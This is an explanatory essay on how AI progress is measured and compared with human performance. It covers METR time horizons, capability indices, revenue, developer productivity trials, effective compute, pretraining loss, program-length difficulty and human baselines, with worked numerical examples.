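Task lengths do not add up the way paid hours do. An employer would pay 1,000 hours of wages for 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complicated system. The horizon therefore measures a kind of difficulty rather than the amount of work a model can do, which depends on its speed and on how many copies its owner can run.

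METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Its human times are for people new to a project, who take longer than staff who know it well. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

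Time horizons also vary with the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest how large the difference can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to extrapolate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap is because the companies' figures are for different models. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

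Those ratios depend on an extrapolation and on the 80% standard. If one in four of a company's tasks were impossible for any agent, no agent could reach 80% overall, however short the tasks. At a lower standard, the company figures look much better. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The same work can therefore give a horizon of minutes or hours, depending on how much failure the user will accept.

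### The bend in 2024

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but METR's line gets steeper around 2024. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, down from 7, which means growth of about 10 times a year instead of 3.3. The ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

The date and size of the change depend on the data. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks more like a gradual speed-up. METR then changed its tasks and acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. It did not retest pre-2023 models on the new set.

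Around that time, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and released models that reason at length before answering. These changes could plausibly have sped up progress, and two measures that began rising faster at the same time seem to confirm that it did speed up.

Lewis thinks the bend could instead come from the tests. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks come mostly from SWAA, and most of the others come from HCAST. The score began rising faster at about the point where the best models passed 25%, which is where the tasks change from mostly SWAA to mostly HCAST. If HCAST tasks have higher discrimination, the same gain in ability raises the score more on those tasks, and so raises the horizon more.

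Longer tasks could well have higher discrimination because a model must get more steps right. A small gain in accuracy per step can then produce a large gain in finished tasks, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task.

Lewis also found that improving a model's results can lower its horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%. METR's original method fits one slope to all of a model's results, so the fitted slope lies between the slow decline in success on short tasks and the fast decline on long ones. Changing the short-task failures to successes makes the curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. If the slope were held fixed, extra successes could only raise the horizon.

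For the ECI, Epoch AI compared the index with three other measures. It found a similar acceleration in METR's horizons and in a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Lewis argues that this pattern fits his explanation:

- WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so it has no switch from older tests to steeper new ones.
- The mathematics group contains only one benchmark from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the others. The bend in this group also seems smaller than in the full index.
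- Across the whole index, the difference in steepness between newer and older benchmarks grows from about 1.5 times to about 2 when Lewis removes a statistical penalty that shrinks the estimated slopes.

His explanation is stronger for the time horizon than for the ECI. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks don't bend the index if the fit gets the slopes right. METR's time-horizon formula doesn't give SWAA and HCAST separate slopes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability don't settle whether he is right, because their model also gives every task the same slope. A better analysis would fit separate slopes to short and long tasks and check whether the bend remains.

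Even if Lewis is right, the length of tasks that models can complete did start doubling faster. The dispute is over whether the models' underlying ability also improved faster, or whether each doubling of task length now requires less improvement than it did for the shortest tasks.

### Willingness to pay and revenue

Money has a true zero and equal units, and it measures something people care about. If a company will pay $60 more a month for a new model than for the old one, the upgrade is worth $60 a month to that company. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, partly because they don't require anyone to define capability in general.

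But the same improvement can be worth very different amounts. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and a person must check every answer at a cost of $20. Ignoring the price of the model, each attempt has this average value:

| Model's accuracy | Value if checking costs $20 | Value if checking costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | less than nothing |
| 40% | $20 | $0 |
| 80% | $60 | $40 |

When checking costs $20, doubling accuracy from 40% to 80% triples the value. If checking costs $40 instead, the same 40% model is worth nothing. The accuracy at which a model is worth nothing therefore depends on the cost of checking.

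Competition distorts the spacing further. Lewis compares this with football, where the best players are only slightly faster than typical professionals but may earn many times as much, because the winners take most of the rewards. A slightly better AI model could likewise win most of a market. Customers will also pay less for a model when its rivals get cheaper, so its market value can fall while its capability stays the same.

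Revenue also depends on the number of customers, so it reflects marketing, the supply of chips, and how quickly businesses change their habits. *METR Time Horizons* notes that AI companies' revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, the same rate as the time horizon, but describes the match as probably a coincidence. Even if the two kept growing at the same rate, that would not show that either is proportional to capability, since both could be exponential functions of something that rises steadily.

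### Productivity trials

Researchers can measure economic value more directly by timing people at work with and without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

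METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include increases in time, so the results don't rule out a slowdown in either group.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Some participants worked on another task while an AI agent was running, so their reported times were hard to interpret.

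Over roughly the same period, the leading models' horizon rose from about one hour to about five. A model can improve enough to do much longer tasks without saving its users proportionally more time. The time saved also depends on how well people use the tools, how well they know the code, and which tasks they hand over. A developer who knows a project well may need less time to fix a problem than to explain it to an AI.

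The available figures from inside AI companies often measure how much people use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these numbers. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that this does not establish a 3.1-fold increase in scientific output. Computing power also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once.

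An employer can also ask whether a model's work is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That result can help an employer decide whether to hand over the work, but a pass-or-fail test does not measure how far short the models fell.

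## Compute, prediction loss and program length as units

Developers can count the operations used to train a model more exactly than they can measure what the trained model can do. Operations, prediction loss and program length in bits all have a zero point and equal units, and researchers have tried to measure AI progress with each of them.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like length, it is a ratio scale, because the operations in two training runs can be added together and zero means no training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, nearly 70 times as many.

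Counting operations leaves out improvements in method. Effective compute includes them by multiplying the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose the 2023 method needs 10^25 operations to reach a given level of performance, and the 2026 method needs 10^24. The gain is tenfold, so a 2026 run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26 operations in 2023 terms.

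Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Ho and colleagues' later estimates, based on their fitted capability scores, were higher but broadly consistent. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year up to 2024. Combined with the 2.8-fold efficiency gain, this would mean that effective compute grew 11 to 14 times a year.

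Prices have fallen at a similar rate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so this is not an estimate of algorithmic gains.

Effective compute is a ratio scale only if a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. Suppose a new method saves no compute on a small run, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 on a run 100 times as large and by a factor of 10 on a run 100,000 times as large. The largest run then has 1,000 times the effective compute of the middle one when measured against the new method, but about 4,000 times when measured against the old method. The choice of reference date therefore changes the ratio between the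 runs but not their order. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 public models and found large differences in how efficiently model families used training compute, though one general formula could describe them all.

Even a perfect ratio scale of effective compute would measure an input. For equal multiples of compute to mean equal gains in capability, multiplying compute by some factor k must add the same amount of capability from any starting point:

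f(kC) − f(C) = the same amount for every C

Logarithms, f(C) = a log C + b, are the only increasing functions that rise by a fixed amount whenever compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. There is some evidence that capability follows this pattern, because the index that Ho and colleagues fitted without using dates or compute rose by a fairly steady 0.55 units a year. If effective compute grew by a steady factor each year over the same period, the index rose in line with the logarithm of effective compute.

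They also found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly linearly with their index, with an increase of 0.55 units corresponding to a horizon 7.6 times as long. At these rates, a model with 100 times the effective compute of another would have a time horizon roughly 40 times as long. How many times "better" the model is therefore depends on which of the two ratio scales is used.

### Why equal multiples of compute buy less and less

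In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers score these predictions by taking the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averaging −ln p over all of them (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is the prediction loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss of zero would require a 100% chance for every correct token.

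Loss falls predictably as compute rises, following a scaling law:

L = E + A / C^α

C is compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because some of what people write is unpredictable. *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how developers fit such curves to small, cheap models and then commit a year of computing time based on the extrapolation.

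Suppose the floor is 0.6, the starting loss is 1.0, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining gap above the floor (so α is about 0.155).

| Compute | Loss | Fall in loss | Gap above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.084 | 0.196 |
| 1,000 | 0.737 | 0.059 | 0.137 |
| 10,000 | 0.696 | 0.041 | 0.096 |

If each row is a year, progress is steady when measured in multiples of compute and slows when measured in loss. The middle row is 50% of the way from the first to the last in multiples of compute, 67% in loss, and 1% in number of operations. Plotting the logarithm of the gap between the loss and its floor gives a straight line again, but this requires knowing the floor.

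### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same data from its own code, which it had kept out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for an unnamed model that produced results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

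The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2.

At METR, Cotra and Denain worked with Tom Cunningham to fit two straight lines to pretraining loss, which meet in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The speedup depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

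As a statement about loss on this set of code, "seven times" is meaningful. It is a ratio of two rates, and it stays the same if one measures loss in bits instead of natural logarithms. But it does not carry over to other axes. Under the scaling law, the growth rate of effective compute is proportional to the rate at which loss falls, divided by the gap above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's data. If we take 0.9 as a typical loss before the change and 0.8 as a typical loss after it, the result depends on the floor as follows:

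| Assumed floor | Gap before | Gap after | Increase in the growth rate of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11 times |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14 times |

Whatever the loss floor is, the increase is more than sevenfold, because the same drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute when the loss is already low. So if the scaling law holds with a constant α, pretraining sped up, though by an uncertain amount.

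The cause of the bend is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. On this reading, the bend is mostly a company catching up, and extrapolating from it would predict next year's progress poorly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement produced the shape of the curve, partly because recent models train more heavily on code. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test dataset is small and that GPT-4o introduced a new way of dividing text into tokens, which can change the loss per token.

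### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend at all on the reinforcement learning developers use after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). That 22-point gap is larger than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on the ECI.

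The algorithmic gain between two models depends on which kind of performance one holds fixed. Whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-4o and o3 saved almost no compute when measured by loss, but its effect on the capability index was equivalent to a large multiple of compute.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each model's ECI from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open models. The models' losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, which weakens the objection that OpenAI measured only code. But the 52% is a ratio of two rates of change in ECI, so it assumes that the index's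 units are equal.

The year in which progress accelerated also depends on whether it is measured by loss or by capability scores. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links to the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Techkoll reports that when the loss began falling quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up to match. Three METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use a long written answer. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss, and OpenAI's balance between this kind of progress and reductions in loss has shifted over time.

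The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, while the slope of Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. He suspects that both increases came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a chart of the best model from any company mixes two separate events.

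Loss can even fail to rank models by capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Developers have no reason to build such a model unless someone sets a limit on loss, but the example shows that the link between loss and capability holds only for models built in similar ways. Theory does not connect loss to specific capabilities either. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

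### Human level on a compute axis

Researchers have mostly used estimates from biology to express human level in units of compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used several "biological anchors" to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor adds up the operations of every nervous system since animals first had neurons, which gives about 10^41. A third anchor, based on the amount of information in the human genome, came to about 10^33, and several others used the size of the brain to guess the size of the network an AI would need.

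The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the fraction of the distance to human level that a model has covered depends almost entirely on which one is right. On a logarithmic scale starting from GPT-3, GPT-4 had passed the lifetime anchor and covered 19% of the distance to the genome anchor and 10% of the distance to the evolution anchor. These figures leave out algorithmic gains, which would raise the last two somewhat. On a linear scale of operations, GPT-4 had covered almost none of the distance to either the genome or the evolution anchor.

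GPT-4 used about 20 times the compute of the lifetime anchor without matching an adult in all areas. This counts against the lifetime anchor as an estimate of what 2020s methods need, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. Yudkowsky objected more generally in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems turn computation into ability in such different ways that the amount one needs is poor evidence of how much the other needs.

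Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach in his 2023 report on a compute-centric model of AI takeoff. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would require about 10^36 operations with 2020 methods, and that AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value, would require one ten-thousandth as many. He used the model mainly to forecast how quickly AI would get from 20% to 100%.

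Davidson's fractions have a clear meaning because they are shares of the value of a defined set of tasks. He uses compute only to predict when AI will reach each share. But he had to rely on judgment to estimate that going from 20% to 100% takes four orders of magnitude more compute. A system that can do 60% of the tasks is two orders of magnitude short of 100% if automation rises evenly over that range, but it could be three or more short if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest.

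### Bits of program length

A benchmark usually takes its difficulty from how people or AI systems perform on it. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, instead grades each question by the program needed to solve it. The measure, Kt, comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

Kt = the minimum, over all programs p that give the answer, of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time)

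A systematic search that gives shorter programs more time needs at most about 2^length × running time steps to find the right one. Kt is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so each extra bit doubles that limit. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 30 bits, or about a billion search steps.

The October 2026 test uses language models in place of a traditional computer. Each question is a sequence to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, which lists the first letters of the chemical elements. The "program" is a hint in ordinary language. Its length depends on the probability a reference model assigns to the hint after seeing the sequence, and its running time is the number of tokens the model needs to work out the answer. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 that takes 512 tokens to carry out totals 19 bits, with 10 for length and 9 for running time.

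Hernández-Orallo gave the questions to twelve language models and defined each one's ability as the difficulty, in bits, at which it succeeds half the time. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 questions passed all his checks. Success fell as Kt rose (rank correlation −0.79), and ability correlated with the ECI (0.76) among the ten models with both scores.

Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale, a stronger claim than Epoch AI makes for its index. But Kt depends on the reference machine. A classic theorem guarantees that the shortest program's length differs between two machines by no more than a constant, but adding a constant to every ability would change the ratios between them. If the bits form a ratio scale, abilities measured with different reference models should be proportional, as lengths in inches and centimetres are. He checked this with three reference models and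 found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the abilities. Those measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B.

High correlations are not enough, since Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures correlate perfectly and are not proportional. The ratios between particular systems are a better test. The curves that Hernández-Orallo fitted imply roughly these abilities in bits:

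| System tested | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 239 | 160 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 121 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 125 | 77 | 98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8 to 2.0 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, whichever reference one uses. Its ratio to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite varies more, from 1.5 to 2.1, and which of Haiku and Flash-Lite ranks higher depends on the reference. Some of this variation may be noise from a small test. The hardest question that Qwen3-8B could certify was 190 bits, so the figure of 239 is an extrapolation.

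Hernández-Orallo is cautious about the result and considers the dependence on the reference model only "partially addressed". The test contains only sequences, and its questions rely on English and Western culture. Finding the shortest possible hint is intractable, so each measured difficulty is an upper bound.

Even if the abilities proved exactly proportional, one could still measure them in either bits or search steps. Both units have a true zero and put the questions in the same order. A system with an ability of 80 bits is halfway from zero to a system with 160 bits, but its ability corresponds to 2^80 (about a trillion trillion) times fewer search steps. Hernández-Orallo prefers bits because a steady rise in them represents exponential growth in search, just as a steady rise on a logarithmic compute chart represents exponential growth in operations. All twelve of his test-takers were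 language models, so humans have not yet been placed on the scale.

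## Where human level lies on a scale

People's abilities vary enormously, so "human level" can refer to very different points on the same scale. At least five are in common use:

- The average adult. Most adults have no training in organic chemistry, for example, so on specialist tasks this level may be barely above zero.
- The median professional, meaning a typical person who does the task for a living.
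- The best expert in the field.
- A team of experts, who can divide up the work and correct each other.
- Better than any person at every task, which is close to the definition in some surveys of AI researchers. Nobody has ever reached this level, because the best surgeon isn't also the best chess player.

GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced four-option science questions, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a system answers half the questions correctly, and we measure its progress from 25%, the score expected from guessing.

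| End point | Score | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people with, or working towards, PhDs in other fields | 21.9% | already passed |
| Experts in the subject, one published figure | about 70% | 56% |
| Experts in the subject, another published figure | 81.2% | 44% |
| A perfect score | 100% | 33% |

Whether the system is more or less than halfway to human level depends on which of the two expert figures is used. The best models have since passed both, with scores of up to 94.6% by August 2026.

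A panel of people sets a higher standard than its average member. On ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker solved 60% of the puzzles, while a panel solved practically all of them. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, well above the average test-taker but below the panel. A panel can score this high without teamwork if it gets credit for every puzzle that at least two members solve. If ten people each solve 60% of the puzzles, and their successes are independent, the panel will get credit for 99.8%. A model also does better with several tries, so a fair comparison with a panel would allow the model more than one.

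### How human baselines go wrong

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found many baselines with small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

Two well-known human scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, come from one person each. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A model that scores 45% is above the student but has half the medallist's score. A large sample can still be narrow. Nearly 97,000 people took one public reasoning test, but most were students and about three-quarters lived in the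 United States.

A human baseline also depends on people's time, tools and pay. In one baseline for FrontierMath, about 40 mathematics students and experts, working in teams, solved 35% of the problems between them in four and a half hours with internet access. More time would probably have raised the figure. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, online crowd workers scored 34.5%, while the benchmark's designers estimated 89.8% for top students. If crowd workers are paid a fixed fee per question, they have a reason to answer quickly, so their score partly measures effort.

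The choice of questions also affects the human baseline. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test from questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model got wrong. Four people tried each of 315 draft questions with pen and paper, without calculators or web search, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then removed questions that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and others that had flaws. On the 136 that remained, 90.8% of the same people's answers were right.

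### Levels based on how many people succeed

Researchers can define levels by how many people could do a task, instead of choosing a reference group for each benchmark. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. They published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* in 2026.

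For each kind of demand, a written guide describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. A classic test of whether someone understands another person's false belief might be level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample of questions agreed well with those of five people.

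The levels are meant to show how few people succeed. For knowledge, they roughly follow the stages of education from elementary to graduate school, and the researchers noticed that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. They extended this rule of thumb to all 18 scales, so one person in 10 should succeed at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

A system's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, judged on questions where no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike a percentage score, this measure does not depend on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower the model's average score from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

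Zhou and colleagues call these ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. They interpret doubling the level as halving the log-odds of success. But on the logistic curve they fit, the log-odds fall by the same amount with each level. For a system with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so neither doubling halves them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the guides only put questions in order, but appeal to a common practice of treating ordered ratings as interval or ratio data if there are at least five levels.

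The ratings predict well whether a model will answer a new question correctly, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. But the predictions come from a random forest, a program that only checks whether each level is above or below various cut-offs. Stretching part of the scale would not change its predictions, so its success supports the order of the levels but not their spacing.

### Estimating success for the whole world

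Romero and colleagues tried to give the levels a firmer basis. If a fraction p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb puts the same questions at levels 1, 2 and 3. The hardest question is therefore twice as demanding as the middle one on the first version of the scale but 1.5 times as demanding on the second. Romero and colleagues also describe their levels as ratio scales, and theirs do have a natural zero, where everyone succeeds. But levels defined this way measure how rare success is among people, and equal steps in rarity aren't necessarily equal steps in capability.

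Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers started with results from five sources: two international school tests, a public reasoning test called ICAR, a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and a benchmark that 189 people in the United States and Britain had taken. They gave language models each question, its success rate and a description of the people who took it. The models then estimated what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds had correctly calculated a man's walking speed from a formula about his steps, and the models used that figure to estimate the success rate for everyone.

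To check the method, the researchers had models predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's. A simple alternative is to assume that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Average error of the models | Average error of the simple assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 percentage points | 7 points |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12–16 points | 13 points |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS they were about as inaccurate as the simple assumption, and their predictions correlated less with the true results (0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83). For one group of countries that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was close to zero. The final step, extrapolating from these samples to the whole world, is harder still, and there are no true figures to check it against.

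With these estimates, Romero and colleagues calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level on the demand scales. Under the rule of thumb, it should become ten times rarer, but they got about 1.3 times for spatial reasoning and 32 times for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. Three levels up, success is about 4 times rarer for comprehension and about 5,000 times rarer for attention, so a three-level lead on one scale isn't equivalent to a three-level lead on the other. For reasoning about other minds, success even became more common at higher levels, probably because the data had few hard questions of that kind.

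A standard based on the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so the researchers note that AI may meet it more easily than one based on healthy, educated adults.

### What a percentile can support

A percentile is the share of a group that a system outperforms. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order doesn't affect it. "Better than 90% of accountants on this exam" is therefore a meaningful claim.

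However, equal steps in percentile are not equal steps in performance. Test makers set IQ scores to follow a bell curve, so moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 16. Suppose a system's IQ score rose from 70 to 130 at a steady 15 points a year. It would overtake 14% of people in the first year, 34% in each of the next two, and 14% in the last. Measured in percentiles, its progress would seem to speed up and then slow down. Percentiles also stop at 100, so they can't measure how far a system has surpassed the best person.

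Levels based on how few people can answer a question don't translate directly into percentiles. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions, each about a different hobby, and everyone has exactly one of these hobbies and can answer only the question about it. If the hobbies are equally common, 1% of people can answer each question. But every person scores 1 out of 100, so a system that scores 50 outperforms everyone, not just 99% of people.

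### When there is more than one skill

A system may be ahead of people in one skill and behind in another, so its overall distance to human level depends on how one combines the gaps. For example, if human level is 100 in both mathematics and writing, on scales with equal units, a system that scores 120 in mathematics and 80 in writing is at human level by its average score but 20 points below by its lower score.

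| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 70 |
| Writing | 50 | 70 |
| Sum of the two gaps | 55 | 60 |
| Straight-line distance | 50 | 42 |

System A is nearer to human level if we add the gaps, but System B is nearer if we use straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared gaps), which is increased more by one large gap than by two moderate ones. Weights can also change the answer. If writing counts twice as much as mathematics, the gaps add up to 105 for A and 90 for B, so B is nearer even by simple addition.

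Benchmarks often set the weights of different subjects by accident. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over all questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry.

Skills above human level make the problem harder. If A's mathematics score rose to 150 while its writing score stayed at 50, its average would be 100, the same as a person's.

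Some comparisons don't need weights. A system that scores 80 in mathematics and 75 in writing is closer to human level than B by any reasonable measure, because both of its gaps are smaller.

The four-scale version of the ECI keeps the skills separate. Its test-takers include nine groups of people, among them the average person, skilled generalists (able people working outside their field) and committees of experts. The results are from late August 2026, before the release of GPT-6:

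| Scale | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Probably above every group |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person and level with skilled generalists, but below experts |
| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had given these tests to the newest models |

Models' lead in scientific knowledge probably comes more from how much they can recall across a whole field than from their ability to do research. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, people with PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

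The table shows the result from the majority of runs. Four runs placed the groups of people differently but fit the scores equally well. They put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles and close to overtaking every group on long practical tasks. The human levels for practical tasks are based on only a handful of measurements, so even the order of models and people on that scale is uncertain.

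### Getting it right every time

A single score can also hide how consistently a system succeeds. The 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four similar questions, which might involve the same kind of count in slightly different pictures. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

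| Requirement | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 100% |
| All 16 answers correct | 80.5–92.4%, averaging 85.8% |

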